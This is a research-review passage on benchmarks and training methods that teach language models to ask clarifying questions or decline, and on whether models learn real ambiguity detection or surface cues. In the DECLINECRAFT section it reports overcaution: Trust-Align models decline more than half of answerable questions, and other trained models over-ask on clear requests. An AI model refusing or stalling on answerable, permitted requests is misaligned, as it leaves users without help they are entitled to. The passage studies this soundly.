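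Cues are easier to see in questions that a language model has made ambiguous. To build an extra test set, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* had GPT-4o remove details from trivia questions. A question about when CNN was founded became "When was it founded?", one about the director of *Back to the Future* became "Who directed that movie?", and one about Uma Thurman's middle name became "What is the middle name?" A rule that asks for clarification whenever a question contains no name sorts all three originals and their rewrites correctly, without any knowledge of what the other words mean.

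*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that reducing wording cues takes a lot of human work. GPT-5 removed a key piece of context from 592 questions, and many became as vague as "Who said that?" Annotators accepted 348, edited 218 and rejected 26, so 41% were unusable as written. When GPT-5 wrote questions with a single correct answer, only 16% needed editing or rejection. The finished dataset matches the versions of each question in topic, format and length, which removes the most obvious cue. However, GPT-5's instructions included example answers with phrases like "that region" and "those tournaments", so a classifier that counted "that" and "those" might still do well.

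### Real requests are short

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from a Warsaw university faculty's documents with 322 questions that students reported in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote things like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

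The generated and student questions barely overlap in length, so length is an excellent sign of whether a machine or a student wrote a question. Kucia and Gawlik report a Cliff's delta of 0.917, which is the share of pairs in which the generated question is longer minus the share in which it is shorter. With ties split evenly, a random generated question is longer than a random student question about 96% of the time.

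A question's length is a poor sign of whether it is clear. Kucia and Gawlik could match 165 of the 322 student questions to a single page that held the answer. The other 157, or 49%, needed live data or personal context, or were too ambiguous to match. Every question about the academic calendar had a matching page, but only 47% of those about class schedules did. "Session end date?" is only three words long, but a chatbot that serves one faculty can answer it from the calendar, while the answer to "Timetable?" may depend on which courses the student takes.

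The students' questions are about as short as the fully vague requests that Zhang and colleagues made for VagueBench. A model that learned from such data to ask for clarification whenever a request is that short would do so for most of the students' questions, including the half that already had a definite answer.

### Requests that look defective

Other cues, such as a sentence that stops halfway, look more reliable than length. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* applied rules of thumb to a search log and flagged 1.2% of the queries as keyboard noise ("asdfghjkl"), unfinished questions ("what is the") or references to something the query doesn't identify ("who sings this").

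The researchers found that 23.8% of the flags they reviewed were right. The precision for all the flagged queries is probably lower, because they stopped sampling patterns that kept producing false alarms. One false alarm was "what kind of word is and", which looks unfinished but has the answer "a conjunction". Another was "hermes is the god of".

Under the decision rule for asking, asking a question whenever one of these signs appears is worthwhile only if a wrong guess on an unclear request is at least 4.2 times as bad as a question. Yet if the reviewed sample is representative, the rules wrongly flagged only about 94,000 of 10.4 million queries, a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Most flags are wrong because visibly defective queries are so rare. On a test set with equal numbers of clear and unclear requests, the same false-alarm rate would look very good.

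The review also can't show how many ambiguous queries the rules missed, because nobody checked the other 99%. The rules can't detect the ambiguity in well-formed questions like "What does Billy Preston play?", where the answer is basketball for the athlete of that name and piano for the musician.

In the benchmark the researchers built from these and other queries, a query's source also almost gives away its label. All 1,512 visibly defective queries come from the search log, which supplied only 99 other queries. A classifier that only recognized the style of search queries would score 96.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the hit rate. The actual classifier scored 99.7% to 99.8%, so it learned more than the source, but only about ten of the 471 queries in a test set could show the difference.

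### Wrong labels

An auditor should also check the labels, because a dataset may mark clear requests as unclear. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* defines a query as ambiguous if it has two valid answers that can't both be true under a single reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is clear by this definition, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. Older methods often treat a variety of answers as evidence of ambiguity, so they would lead an assistant to ask whether the user wants the city or the country.

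The researchers applied their definition to 1,679 questions from AmbigNQ, the dataset behind AmbigQA. They changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous questions. This means 605 were originally labeled ambiguous, and about a third of those did not meet the new definition. Two of the researchers independently labeled 150 queries and agreed on 88%, so the definition is usable but leaves room for judgment.

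This definition of ambiguity doesn't cover every request that deserves a clarifying question. Two laptop recommendations don't contradict each other, so "Recommend a laptop" would count as unambiguous. The researchers also excluded queries that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?" Their labels are better for testing whether a model detects competing readings than whether it detects a missing preference.

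Deletion produces errors of a different kind. It may leave a valid new task, or a gap that anyone could fill from context. Pu and colleagues check for both in LHAW. The two estimates that guide their choice of what to remove are scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail. Guessability is 0 if an agent could not recover the value and 1 if the value is obvious. The priority for removal is

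criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, since only the user can supply it. The name of an input file scores 0.5, because an agent might find it by listing the folder.

These scores are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues check them against the agent runs, recording how often the agents succeed and whether they all end in the same state. If every attempt fails in the same way, a language model judges whether the agents actually completed a new, valid task. The table shows the results for up to 233 degraded versions of office tasks per method.

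| Method | Agents always fail | Results vary | Agents reliably fill the gap | New valid task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the information | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 |
| Replace it with vague words | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 |
| Replace it with generic words | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 |

In 33 of 233 versions (14%), deletion left either a new task or a gap that agents reliably filled. A recipe that labeled every deletion "ask" would mislabel these. On a balanced dataset with that error rate, a perfect detector of missing information would answer 14% of the requests labeled unclear and score only 93%. The invented model that asks only when the prompt is short scored 92.5% on its manufactured data. Labeling errors of this size can therefore give real detection and cue-matching nearly the same score, and a model could beat the perfect detector only by learning traces of the deletion.

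Vague replacements cut the share of such errors to about 7%, but they put vague words into the request. One task told an agent to color the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, with an exact color code, and to center all the values. The vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue", which makes it clear that a detail is missing but gives a model a phrase to memorize. The generic version asked for "an appropriate color", which many people would read as permission to choose. Deletion left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which a model could recognize as damaged without working out what was missing.

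The column for tasks at which agents always fail also needs some caution. The agent in this test, Gemini 3 Flash, completed only 69% of these office tasks in three attempts, even with full instructions. In the final selection, 40 versions are labeled as consistent failures, and the agent completed the original tasks with full instructions for only 63% of those. For the rest, its failure doesn't show that the deleted information mattered. For their two other sources, Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that every reference model could complete.

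VagueBench's labels come from human judges, who chose to ask for clarification on nearly all the vague requests. An unprompted Qwen model did so on 2% or fewer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to suppressed behavior in the model. But the judges could see the complete versions of the requests, so some of the difference may come from vague requests that look clear to anyone who hasn't seen the complete versions.

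### Cues that a model may not use

An audit measures what a classifier could get from the wording, but a fine-tuned model may have relied on something else. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) gives an example from conversations in which people seek advice. Prompts written in one dense style got worse responses. Length alone identified that style well, since a random prompt in it was longer than a random other prompt about 87% of the time. But length could not be the whole cause of the worse responses. When the researchers sorted the prompts into five bands by length, the dense prompts did worse in every band, even among prompts of 3 to 14 tokens.

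Even if length predicts the label with 90% accuracy, a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification might likewise have learned to look for missing details. The RoBERTa model with the most initial training tended to follow grammar even when a surface rule would have worked equally well. A high baseline weakens the evidence that a model detects ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the model relies on surface cues. A low baseline is reassuring only about the features the audit measured. An audit of SQuAD 2.0 that measured only question length would miss that the word "never" helps predict the label.

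## Training experiments scored on the same kind of data

An audit can list the cues in a dataset, but only an experiment can show what a model does after training on it. Most researchers test the trained model on held-out requests created the same way as the training data. These tests can't show whether the model is detecting ambiguity or matching cues. They can test the threshold account if researchers report false alarms as well as hits, but several research groups report only hits.

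### Prompting and training on VagueBench

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, on 250 complete VagueBench queries and both vague versions of each, all held out of training. They tested it without further training, first on its own, then with a prompt saying it may ask a question when necessary, and then with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an older method that uses extra computation to weigh the model's uncertainty. They also trained two versions on the remaining data, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of each kind of request on which the model asked a question. The d′ and c values follow from those shares, and c compares fully vague with complete requests.

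| Qwen3.5-27B | Fully vague | Intent-vague | Complete | d′, fully vague | d′, intent-vague | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.10 |
| Encouraging prompt | 47.2% | 38.4% | 42.8% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 62.4% | 58.8% | 56.4% | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.6% | 82.0% | 6.4% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.2% | 88.4% | 5.2% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.14 |

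With the prompt, the model asked about nearly half of the fully vague requests and nearly half of the complete ones. The prompt moved the threshold for asking but left sensitivity (d′) at about 0.1. Training raised d′ to 2.6 and 3.0. The prompted model and the one trained by reinforcement learning have nearly the same threshold (c), so they differ almost entirely in measured sensitivity.

The prompted model is also a better baseline than the untrained model without the prompt, which asked only five questions about 250 fully vague requests and four about 250 complete ones. With the prompt, it asked more than a hundred in each group, enough to estimate its d′ to within about ±0.2. If Qwen could already tell these requests apart and was merely reluctant to ask, the difference should have appeared once the prompt removed the reluctance. No difference appeared, so the simple threshold account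 fails here.

The results are still consistent with the looser version of the explanation, in which training connects asking to something the model already represents. They are also consistent with training teaching the model to detect ambiguity or to match cues. Training may also have partly taught Qwen which queries the dataset counts as complete. A language model made those judgments, and the prompted Qwen may have had reasonable questions about some of the queries judged complete.

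### What is left when length is a weak cue

The intent-vague requests keep their details, so they should be nearly as long as the originals. A model that relied only on length would do well on the fully vague requests and badly on these. But the trained models asked about the intent-vague requests almost as often, 82.0% and 88.4% of the time, which a pure length rule can't easily explain.

The model could still use the blurred verb as a cue, along with changes to the phrase around it, such as "I need X" becoming "How is X". The same rewriting instructions produced the training and test sets, so the model may have earned these scores by reacting to such wording.

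One of the example conversations is some evidence against this. A user writes only "Short-term stocks for next Monday," and the trained model asks whether the user wants recommendations or technical analysis. The user's choice of recommendations makes the goal clear, but the model still asks about appetite for risk and identifies that missing information in its written reasoning. It then asks whether the user is a retail investor, which seems less necessary, before answering. A reaction to the first verb wouldn't produce the second question. But the researchers chose the example, and the training data contained many conversations in which questions about details followed a question about the goal.

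Without special training, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 10.8% of the fully vague requests but only 1.6% of the intent-vague ones, which fits the suspicion that many intent-vague requests need no question.

The final answers support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each answer covered the goals and details of the original request, from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score by 0.29 on fully vague requests, 0.15 on intent-vague requests, and 0.16 on complete requests, even though the model hardly ever asked questions about the complete ones. So the questions seem to have helped when details were missing, but the whole gain on intent-vague requests could have come from writing better answers in general.

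### Questions about financial tables

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about company accounts. For example, a user asks for net sales "from cream and other", and the model should ask which year, because the table covers 2018 and 2019.

| Model | Asks on ambiguous turns | Asks on clear turns | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
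| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.3% | 0.1% | too few questions |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 68.1% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 71.3% | 0.9% | 2.9 |

Qwen's hit rate rose while its false-alarm rate fell. Lowering a threshold can't produce both changes, so these results are stronger evidence against the simple threshold account than VagueBench's are.

In these conversations, a question's length is a poor guide to whether it is ambiguous. "How about ProBugs Kefir?" is clear because the user has just said which years matter, while the much longer "What is the percentage change in net sales in that period?" is missing a product category. To classify both correctly by understanding them, a model has to compare each question with the table and with what the user has already said. But it could also rely on the wording, since a turn that opens with "How about"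 is probably a follow-up and probably clear. The gaps in the published examples all concern a year or a category, so even a model that does detect missing information might only be checking for two or three familiar items.

Su and Healey also varied how often the training data contained questions. They had GPT-4o add three exchanges to every conversation and varied the share of these that called for clarification from 10% to 90%. The trained Llama's hit rate stayed between 75% and 80%, and its false alarm rate between 1.3% and 2.3%, with no steady trend in either. If training worked mostly by making the model more likely to ask, a ninefold increase in added questions should have affected these rates.

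Another of their experiments shows that a model can be told what a question leaves out and still not ask about it. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence reason for each reply, such as that the table gives figures for both years and the user didn't name one. When Llama saw these reasons without any fine-tuning, it asked on only 52% of ambiguous turns and answered the rest. After fine-tuning on conversations with reasons, it asked on 96% of ambiguous turns when it saw a reason and on 69% when it didn't.

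This result seems to fit the looser threshold account. Training taught Llama to act on a stated gap, and most of the remaining misses came from gaps that nobody had stated. The evidence is weaker because GPT-4o was given whether the correct reply was a question, and its reasons may have revealed this. Some of the reasons were also unhelpful.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC. When they prompted it to choose at each turn between asking and answering, it asked on 32.9% of ambiguous questions and 41.0% of clear ones. As on VagueBench, allowing the model to ask led it to ask in the wrong places. They also trained the model briefly with supervision, for 84 steps on about 1,300 conversations, after which it never asked. Su and Healey trained for eight passes over their data. Both groups call this supervised fine-tuning, so the term alone doesn't indicate how much training a model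 received.

### Better questions don't guarantee better answers

The answers improved much less than the decisions to ask. Over all turns, the share of correct final answers rose from 26% to 34% for Llama and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. On ambiguous turns where the trained models rightly asked, Llama answered correctly only 28% of the time and Qwen only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that using the user's reply is the main bottleneck.

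Their measure doesn't quite isolate that. The simulated user gave a useful reply only if the model's question matched the reference question, and otherwise said "irrelevant". A model that asked about the wrong missing detail therefore got credit for asking but received no information to help it answer. The models also got more than 60% of clear turns wrong, so some of the trouble comes from reading tables and calculating from them.

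Wu and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in ClarifyCoder, their fine-tuned programming model. It asked for clarification on 63.6% of unclear problems, up from 24.1%, but after receiving answers it solved only 29.4% of them, down from 42.0%. Its clarification training examples end with the question, so they gave the model no practice in using a reply.

The untrained model almost never asked about problems with contradictory requirements, but it still solved 67.1% of them, not far below the 73.6% it solved on ordinary problems. It usually guessed correctly which requirement to follow. If a model should ask only when the answer would help enough to justify the question, it had little reason to ask about most of these problems, even though each contained a real defect.

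### Uneven gains on programming problems

ClarifyCoder does not report a false-alarm rate. On ordinary, clear problems, the trained model solved 74.9% at the first attempt, slightly more than before training. A response that asks a question instead of giving code fails the tests, so if the model was free to ask, it did so on at most about a quarter of these problems, which rules out severe over-asking but not moderate over-asking.

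The hit rates are still informative because Wu and colleagues report them separately for three kinds of defect. If training only lowered one threshold, and the evidence has the same spread for all three kinds, each hit rate should have risen by the same number of standard deviations. The last column gives each change as z(after) − z(before).

| Defect in the problem | Asks before | Asks after | Movement |
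|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 1.8% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| Several possible readings | 15.2% | 62.8% | 1.4 |
| Missing requirement | 51.2% | 76.2% | 0.7 |

The shift for contradictions is three times the shift for missing requirements. Unequal spreads could produce this only if they differed about threefold, which seems like a large difference. It is more likely that training changed what the model responds to. The untrained model already noticed many missing requirements, some of which leave a sentence incomplete, but it almost never questioned a contradiction. A contradiction also doesn't necessarily make a problem shorter, so length probably doesn't explain the largest gain.

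The problems in this test were adapted from a human-made set, while Gemini wrote the training problems, so the two are less likely to share quirks of wording than on VagueBench. But the researchers reworded some test problems because the originals didn't reliably lead models to ask, and they may have made the defects more obvious than users would.

### Over-asking and over-declining

False alarm rates after supervised training were 6.4% on VagueBench and about 1% on PACIFIC. These results don't support the expectation, often held by critics of clarification training, that it generally makes models ask too many questions. But false alarms should be lowest under these conditions, since the clear test requests resemble the clear requests in training.

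*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, using material those models had not been trained for. The test has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Each model receives five passages from an old copy of the game's wiki, but 300 of the questions, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives, are about things added later. A model should answer "I don't know" to those 300 and attempt the other 700.

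Two of the fine-tuned models were trained with Trust-Align, which teaches a model to decline unless the supplied documents contain the answer. A third, Abstain-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning to say that it doesn't know and to state what is missing. Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt template, so Thakur and colleagues also used that template with its base model. The rates marked "about" in the table are derived from the models' accuracy figures.

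| Model | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Abstain-R1 template | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The Trust-Align models attempted about 43% of the answerable questions, and the ones they declined were only slightly harder than average. The other models in the study scored 65.7% on the 395 answerable questions that the 3B model declined and 64.5% on those that the 7B model declined, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions.

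Thakur and colleagues point out that their test allows a model to use its own knowledge, while Trust-Align trains models to rely only on the documents. This difference can't explain much of the declining, because the five supplied passages included the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. A model that relied only on the passages would have had reason to decline at most about 9% of those questions.

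The calculated d′ of both Trust-Align models fell, but they may not have become worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Their thresholds dropped by about two standard deviations. If the spreads are unequal by 1.5 to 1, as in the earlier example, a drop that large would by itself lower the calculated d′ by 0.6 or 0.7, roughly as much as it fell. The threshold account therefore fits these two models rather well, although it fails on VagueBench and PACIFIC.

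Abstain-R1 is different. Most of its increase in declining came from the template, which raised the original model's rate on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 75.7% without any training. With the template held fixed, training raised that rate by another 12 percentage points and the rate on answerable questions by fewer than 3, so d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.8. Part of this improvement could be a change of phrasing. The study gives no credit for wrongly insisting that an item doesn't exist, so a model that learned to say "I don't know" instead would score higher without recognizing any more unanswerable questions.

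Surface cues would not have helped much on this test. A classifier that saw only the phrasing of the questions, with the names of game items removed, ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

An older explanation for excessive declining comes from Runchuan Zhu and colleagues, who published a training method called CRaFT in 2024. Training sets for abstention often keep the answers to questions the model gets right and replace the others with "I don't know." Two questions that the model represents almost identically can then receive opposite labels, and the model may learn to decline both. The labels can also go out of date during training, as the model becomes able to answer questions still labeled "I don't know." CRaFT therefore considers the model's certainty as well as its correctness, and uses a short trial run to identify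 questions the model is about to learn to answer.

Trust-Align bases its labels on documents instead, so only the first problem could apply to it. But the idea suggests why false alarms were so low on VagueBench. A vague request is similar to its original and has the opposite label, but the weakened verb distinguishes them nearly every time. Without such a consistent, visible difference in the data, a model may have to choose between overlooking gaps and declining too often.

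### What the questions ask about

The wording of a model's question is evidence of whether the model detected a particular gap in the request, which a count of questions can't show. A model that detected the gap should ask about it, while one reacting to a cue may ask something generic or something the user has already answered.

CLARITI is the half-trained bug-report model that did both of these things. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) give the example of asking what exit code the build returns when the report already states that it fails with exit code 1. Early in reinforcement learning, most of CLARITI's question sets failed a check that rejects sets with too many questions the report already answers.

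To correct this, they scored each set of questions on four measures between 0 and 1. The first is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer. The second penalizes questions that resemble each other or those asked about other reports. The third is the share that can be answered from the full report, which stands in for what a user would know. The fourth gives more weight to information that helps a coding agent fix bugs. The reward is the average of the four, but a set that fails one measure scores 0 on it and isn't checked on the later ones. The order matters because questions about something already in the incomplete report are easy to answer and would otherwise score well on the third measure.

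| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share that sought missing, available information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| CLARITI after supervised training | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the third measure | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI with all four | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |

The complete reward made the questions much more useful, and CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. An agent given the full report fixed 41.6% of the bugs, so the questions recovered most of the fixes lost when the report was incomplete. But the share of questions that addressed a real gap hardly changed (last column). Both before and after reinforcement learning, more than 60% of CLARITI's questions concerned something that the report already stated or that the full version didn't contain. The trained model found twice as many real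 gaps per report because it asked twice as many questions.

CLARITI also asked about more valuable subjects. Error messages accounted for 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. The fourth measure gives error messages the highest weight of any category, about five times that of external references, so the model may have learned that asking for an error message is usually useful. It could learn this without learning to notice when a particular report lacks one. All 250 test reports were incomplete, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues couldn't measure how often CLARITI would ask about a complete one. In one case it asked nothing where GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report couldn't answer, which is encouraging but only one example.

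### Rewarding the information gained

Li and colleagues reward the effect of a question more directly in CIGAsk, their method for training models on PACIFIC. After the model asks and a simulated user replies, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply and once with the reply removed. The information gain is

ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)

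If a reply raises that probability from 10% to 60%, the gain is ln 6, or about 1.8. "Could you provide more context?" produces little gain, because the user in the researchers' example just repeats the question. "Which period are you asking about?" gets the user to give the date, which identifies the right figure in the table. The copy has to stay frozen, because when the researchers let the model being trained score its own clarifying questions, it asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87.3% when the frozen copy did the scoring.

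This reward applies only after the model has asked a question, so a second reward covers the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one, and gets 0 for answering a clear one directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without each reward, always keeping an ordinary reward for the final answer.

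| Rewards besides the final answer | Asks on ambiguous | Asks on clear | d′ | c | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.657 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.733 |
| Ask-or-answer bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.700 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.768 |

Most of the improvement in deciding when to ask came from the bonus. Adding information gain to it left d′ almost unchanged, but made the model more likely to ask and improved the answers that followed. So a model can learn to ask better questions without getting much better at choosing when to ask them. In the second row, neither reward uses the dataset's ambiguity labels, yet d′ rose from 0.5 to 0.8. This suggests that a model can learn a little about when to ask just from finding out which questions help. The bonus is much more effective, but it rewards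 agreement with the labels, so a model can also earn it by using any cue that predicts them.

The bonus also encourages some over-asking. Suppose the model assigns probability q to a question being ambiguous. The average reward is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) for asking and −0.3q for answering, so asking is better whenever q is above one third. If answering a clear question also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half. The bonus therefore explains part of the 26.0% false-alarm rate, but not all of it. The same recipe applied to Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, gave 81.3% hits and only 3.1% false alarms. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap between the two models may be due to chance.

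## Transfer tests: from manufactured gaps to natural ambiguity

In a transfer test, researchers train a model on one collection of requests and test it on another. The value of the test depends on what the two collections have in common. If the second covers new subjects but its makers removed details in the same way, a model that relies on cues left by the removal may still do well. Natural requests lack most of these cues, but their gaps may also be subtler, so a poor result on them doesn't prove that the model was relying on cues.

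### Questions that turned out to have several answers

The main test of natural ambiguity is *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), whose questions come from people using Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. One user, probably unaware that the question had two answers, asked, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and reached cinemas on November 16.

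In a sample of 100 questions, 39% left open which event the user meant. For instance, a couple in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another 23% left open which person or thing the user meant, such as which of two football players called Clay Matthews. A further 27% left open some property, such as whether an episode count includes a special.

Annotators usually needed several searches and several Wikipedia pages to find these ambiguities, and they still missed some. They found more than one answer for 47% of the training questions, each checked by one annotator, and for 51% of the development questions, each checked by two annotators and a validator. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to answers that the single annotator overlooked.

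This makes AmbigQA a hard test for a model trained on degraded prompts. The vague requests in VagueBench have vague verbs, and many have lost most of their details. AmbigQA questions normally have a precise question word and a named subject whether or not they are ambiguous, and both kinds come from the same search log. A rule based on length or vague verbs should therefore be nearly useless for telling them apart. Detecting the ambiguity also requires knowledge of the rival answers. For example, a model that has never learned about the London premiere has no basis for asking which release date the user wants.

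Asking may not be the best response either. In Min and colleagues' task, a system returns every answer, each with a rewritten question that fits it, so the user doesn't have to reply again. A reply that gave both Harry Potter dates would satisfy most people, but a test that only records whether the model asked would count it as a miss.

### The VagueBench models on AmbigQA

Zhang and colleagues tested their reinforcement-trained models on AmbigQA without further training. Qwen3.5-27B, which asked for clarification on roughly 90% of the vague requests in VagueBench, did so on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Gemma3-27B, an open Google model trained the same way, asked for clarification on 34.4%. Before training, each model had done so on 1.1% of the AmbigQA questions.

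They don't report how often the models asked about clear questions, but they do report an F1 score for the whole development set, and the false-alarm rate follows from it. If s is the share of questions that are ambiguous,

F1 = 2sH ÷ (s + sH + (1 − s)FA)

and therefore

FA = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × (2H ÷ F1 − 1 − H)

Min and colleagues found a single answer for 49% of the development questions, so the share of ambiguous questions, s, is about 0.51. Gemma's hit rate, H, is 0.344 and its F1 is 0.447, which gives a false-alarm rate, FA, of 1.04 × 0.195, or about 20%.

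The share is uncertain because the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a question had one answer or several. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, found that only 830 of the 2,002 development questions had a single answer in every accepted annotation. This implies that about 150 questions were disputed. If Zhang and colleagues counted them as ambiguous, s would be 0.59. The table shows the results for both values of s. The first two columns of figures come from the published paper, and the rest are calculated from them.

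| Model after training | Asks on ambiguous | F1 | Asks on clear (s = 0.51) | d′ | Asks on clear (s = 0.59) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.3% | 26.3% | 8.0% | 0.43 | 10.8% | 0.25 |
| Gemma3-27B | 34.4% | 44.7% | 20.3% | 0.43 | 27.6% | 0.19 |

Each d′ has a sampling error of about ±0.15. On VagueBench's fully vague requests, the same Qwen model had a d′ of 3.0. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, a model with a d′ of 0.43 would pick out the ambiguous one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

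The F1 scores make the transfer look better than this. F1 rises steeply with the hit rate, even when a model asks indiscriminately. A model that asked about a random 34.4% of all questions would score 41.1%, not far below Gemma's 44.7%. At Qwen's rate of 16.3%, random asking would score 24.7%, compared with Qwen's 26.3%. A model that asked about every question would beat both with 67.5%. Nearly all of the rise in F1 from about 2% therefore comes from asking more often, with only a few points from asking about the ambiguous questions.

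The two models have the same d′ at both shares, within sampling error, although Gemma asks for clarification twice as often. Their F1 scores differ because they have different thresholds for asking.

### Is it a suppressed ability that transfers?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking is "a transferable capability: one that is suppressed by default but recoverable" through training. The claim of transfer seems right in a weak sense. Both models ask more on a kind of question they never trained on, and they ask more about ambiguous questions than about clear ones. A model that only matched cues, none of which appeared in AmbigQA, would have a d′ of zero, and even the lower estimates are probably above that. But the margin is small enough that a few coarse regularities could explain it. For example, questions about when a new season of a show comes out are often ambiguous, and a model could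 learn to ask for clarification on all of them without considering the possible answers.

It is harder to establish whether the ability was suppressed before training. On the threshold account, the untrained models would already have had a d′ of about 0.4 but asked too rarely to show it. The published figures can't settle this because they are rounded. The untrained Qwen may have asked for clarification on anywhere from 0% to 11% of the clear questions, and the untrained Gemma on up to 6%. An untrained model with a prompt that encouraged questions would have been a better baseline, as it was on VagueBench, but Zhang and colleagues compare the trained models only with untrained ones that had no such prompt.

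In their results, GPT-5.4, which had no such training, asked about only 5.1% of the ambiguous questions and scored 9.6% on F1. These figures imply that it asked about roughly 1% of the clear questions and had a d′ of about 0.6, although with so few questions the estimate is rough. Evidently a model can reach this level of discrimination on AmbigQA without clarification fine-tuning, even while hardly ever asking. This fits the threshold account fairly well, but GPT-5.4 is a different and probably stronger model, so its results don't show what Qwen or Gemma could do before training.

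The second transfer test in the same study used MultiWOZ 2.4, in which an assistant completes a task by collecting the details it needs from a simulated user. Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%, and Gemma's from 15.1% to 17.8%. These gains are weak evidence of better ambiguity detection, because success also depends on carrying out the task, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the measure doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Gemma also gained much less than Qwen on this test and much more on AmbigQA, which is odd if the same recovered ability produced both gains. GPT-5.4 completed 39.9% of the tasks, far more than either trained model, even though it tended not to ask for clarification on AmbigQA.

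### How well can anything detect this ambiguity?

A d′ of 0.4 looks dismal beside a d′ of 3.0, but AmbigQA is difficult for systems built for the purpose too. Researchers usually report a detector's performance as AUROC, the chance that it gives a random ambiguous question a higher score than a random clear one. With two bell curves of equal width,

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Nahum and colleagues compared six detectors on 1,660 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. The best was Clarification Ensembling with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. This method writes several clarified versions of a question, answers each one several times, and measures how much the answers depend on the version. Its AUROC was 0.72, which gives a d′ of √2 × z(0.72) = 0.82. A further detector, CLARA, had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73 depending on its settings, so its best d′ was 0.87.

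Detectors using open models scored lower. The best one using GPT-OSS-120B had an AUROC of 0.66 (d′ = 0.58), and the best using Llama-3.2-90B had 0.64 (d′ = 0.51). These detectors also had advantages that the VagueBench models lacked. Their prompts included similar examples from AmbigQA's training questions, and Nahum and colleagues had dropped the questions on which annotators disagreed. Compared with these results, a d′ of 0.43 is respectable for a 27-billion-parameter model given no AmbigQA examples, and even a d′ of 0.2 does not amount to a collapse in performance.

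Attaching a Wikipedia passage to each question doesn't seem to help with detecting ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on three models, using 500 AmbigQA questions with passages attached, and AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.63. With Gemma-3-27B, which Zhang and colleagues trained, the best detector reached 0.56, a d′ of 0.22. Asking the model whether the question was ambiguous gave 0.50, or chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that a long passage leads the model to settle on one reading. The untrained Gemma might do better without the passage, so these figures can't serve as its missing baseline.

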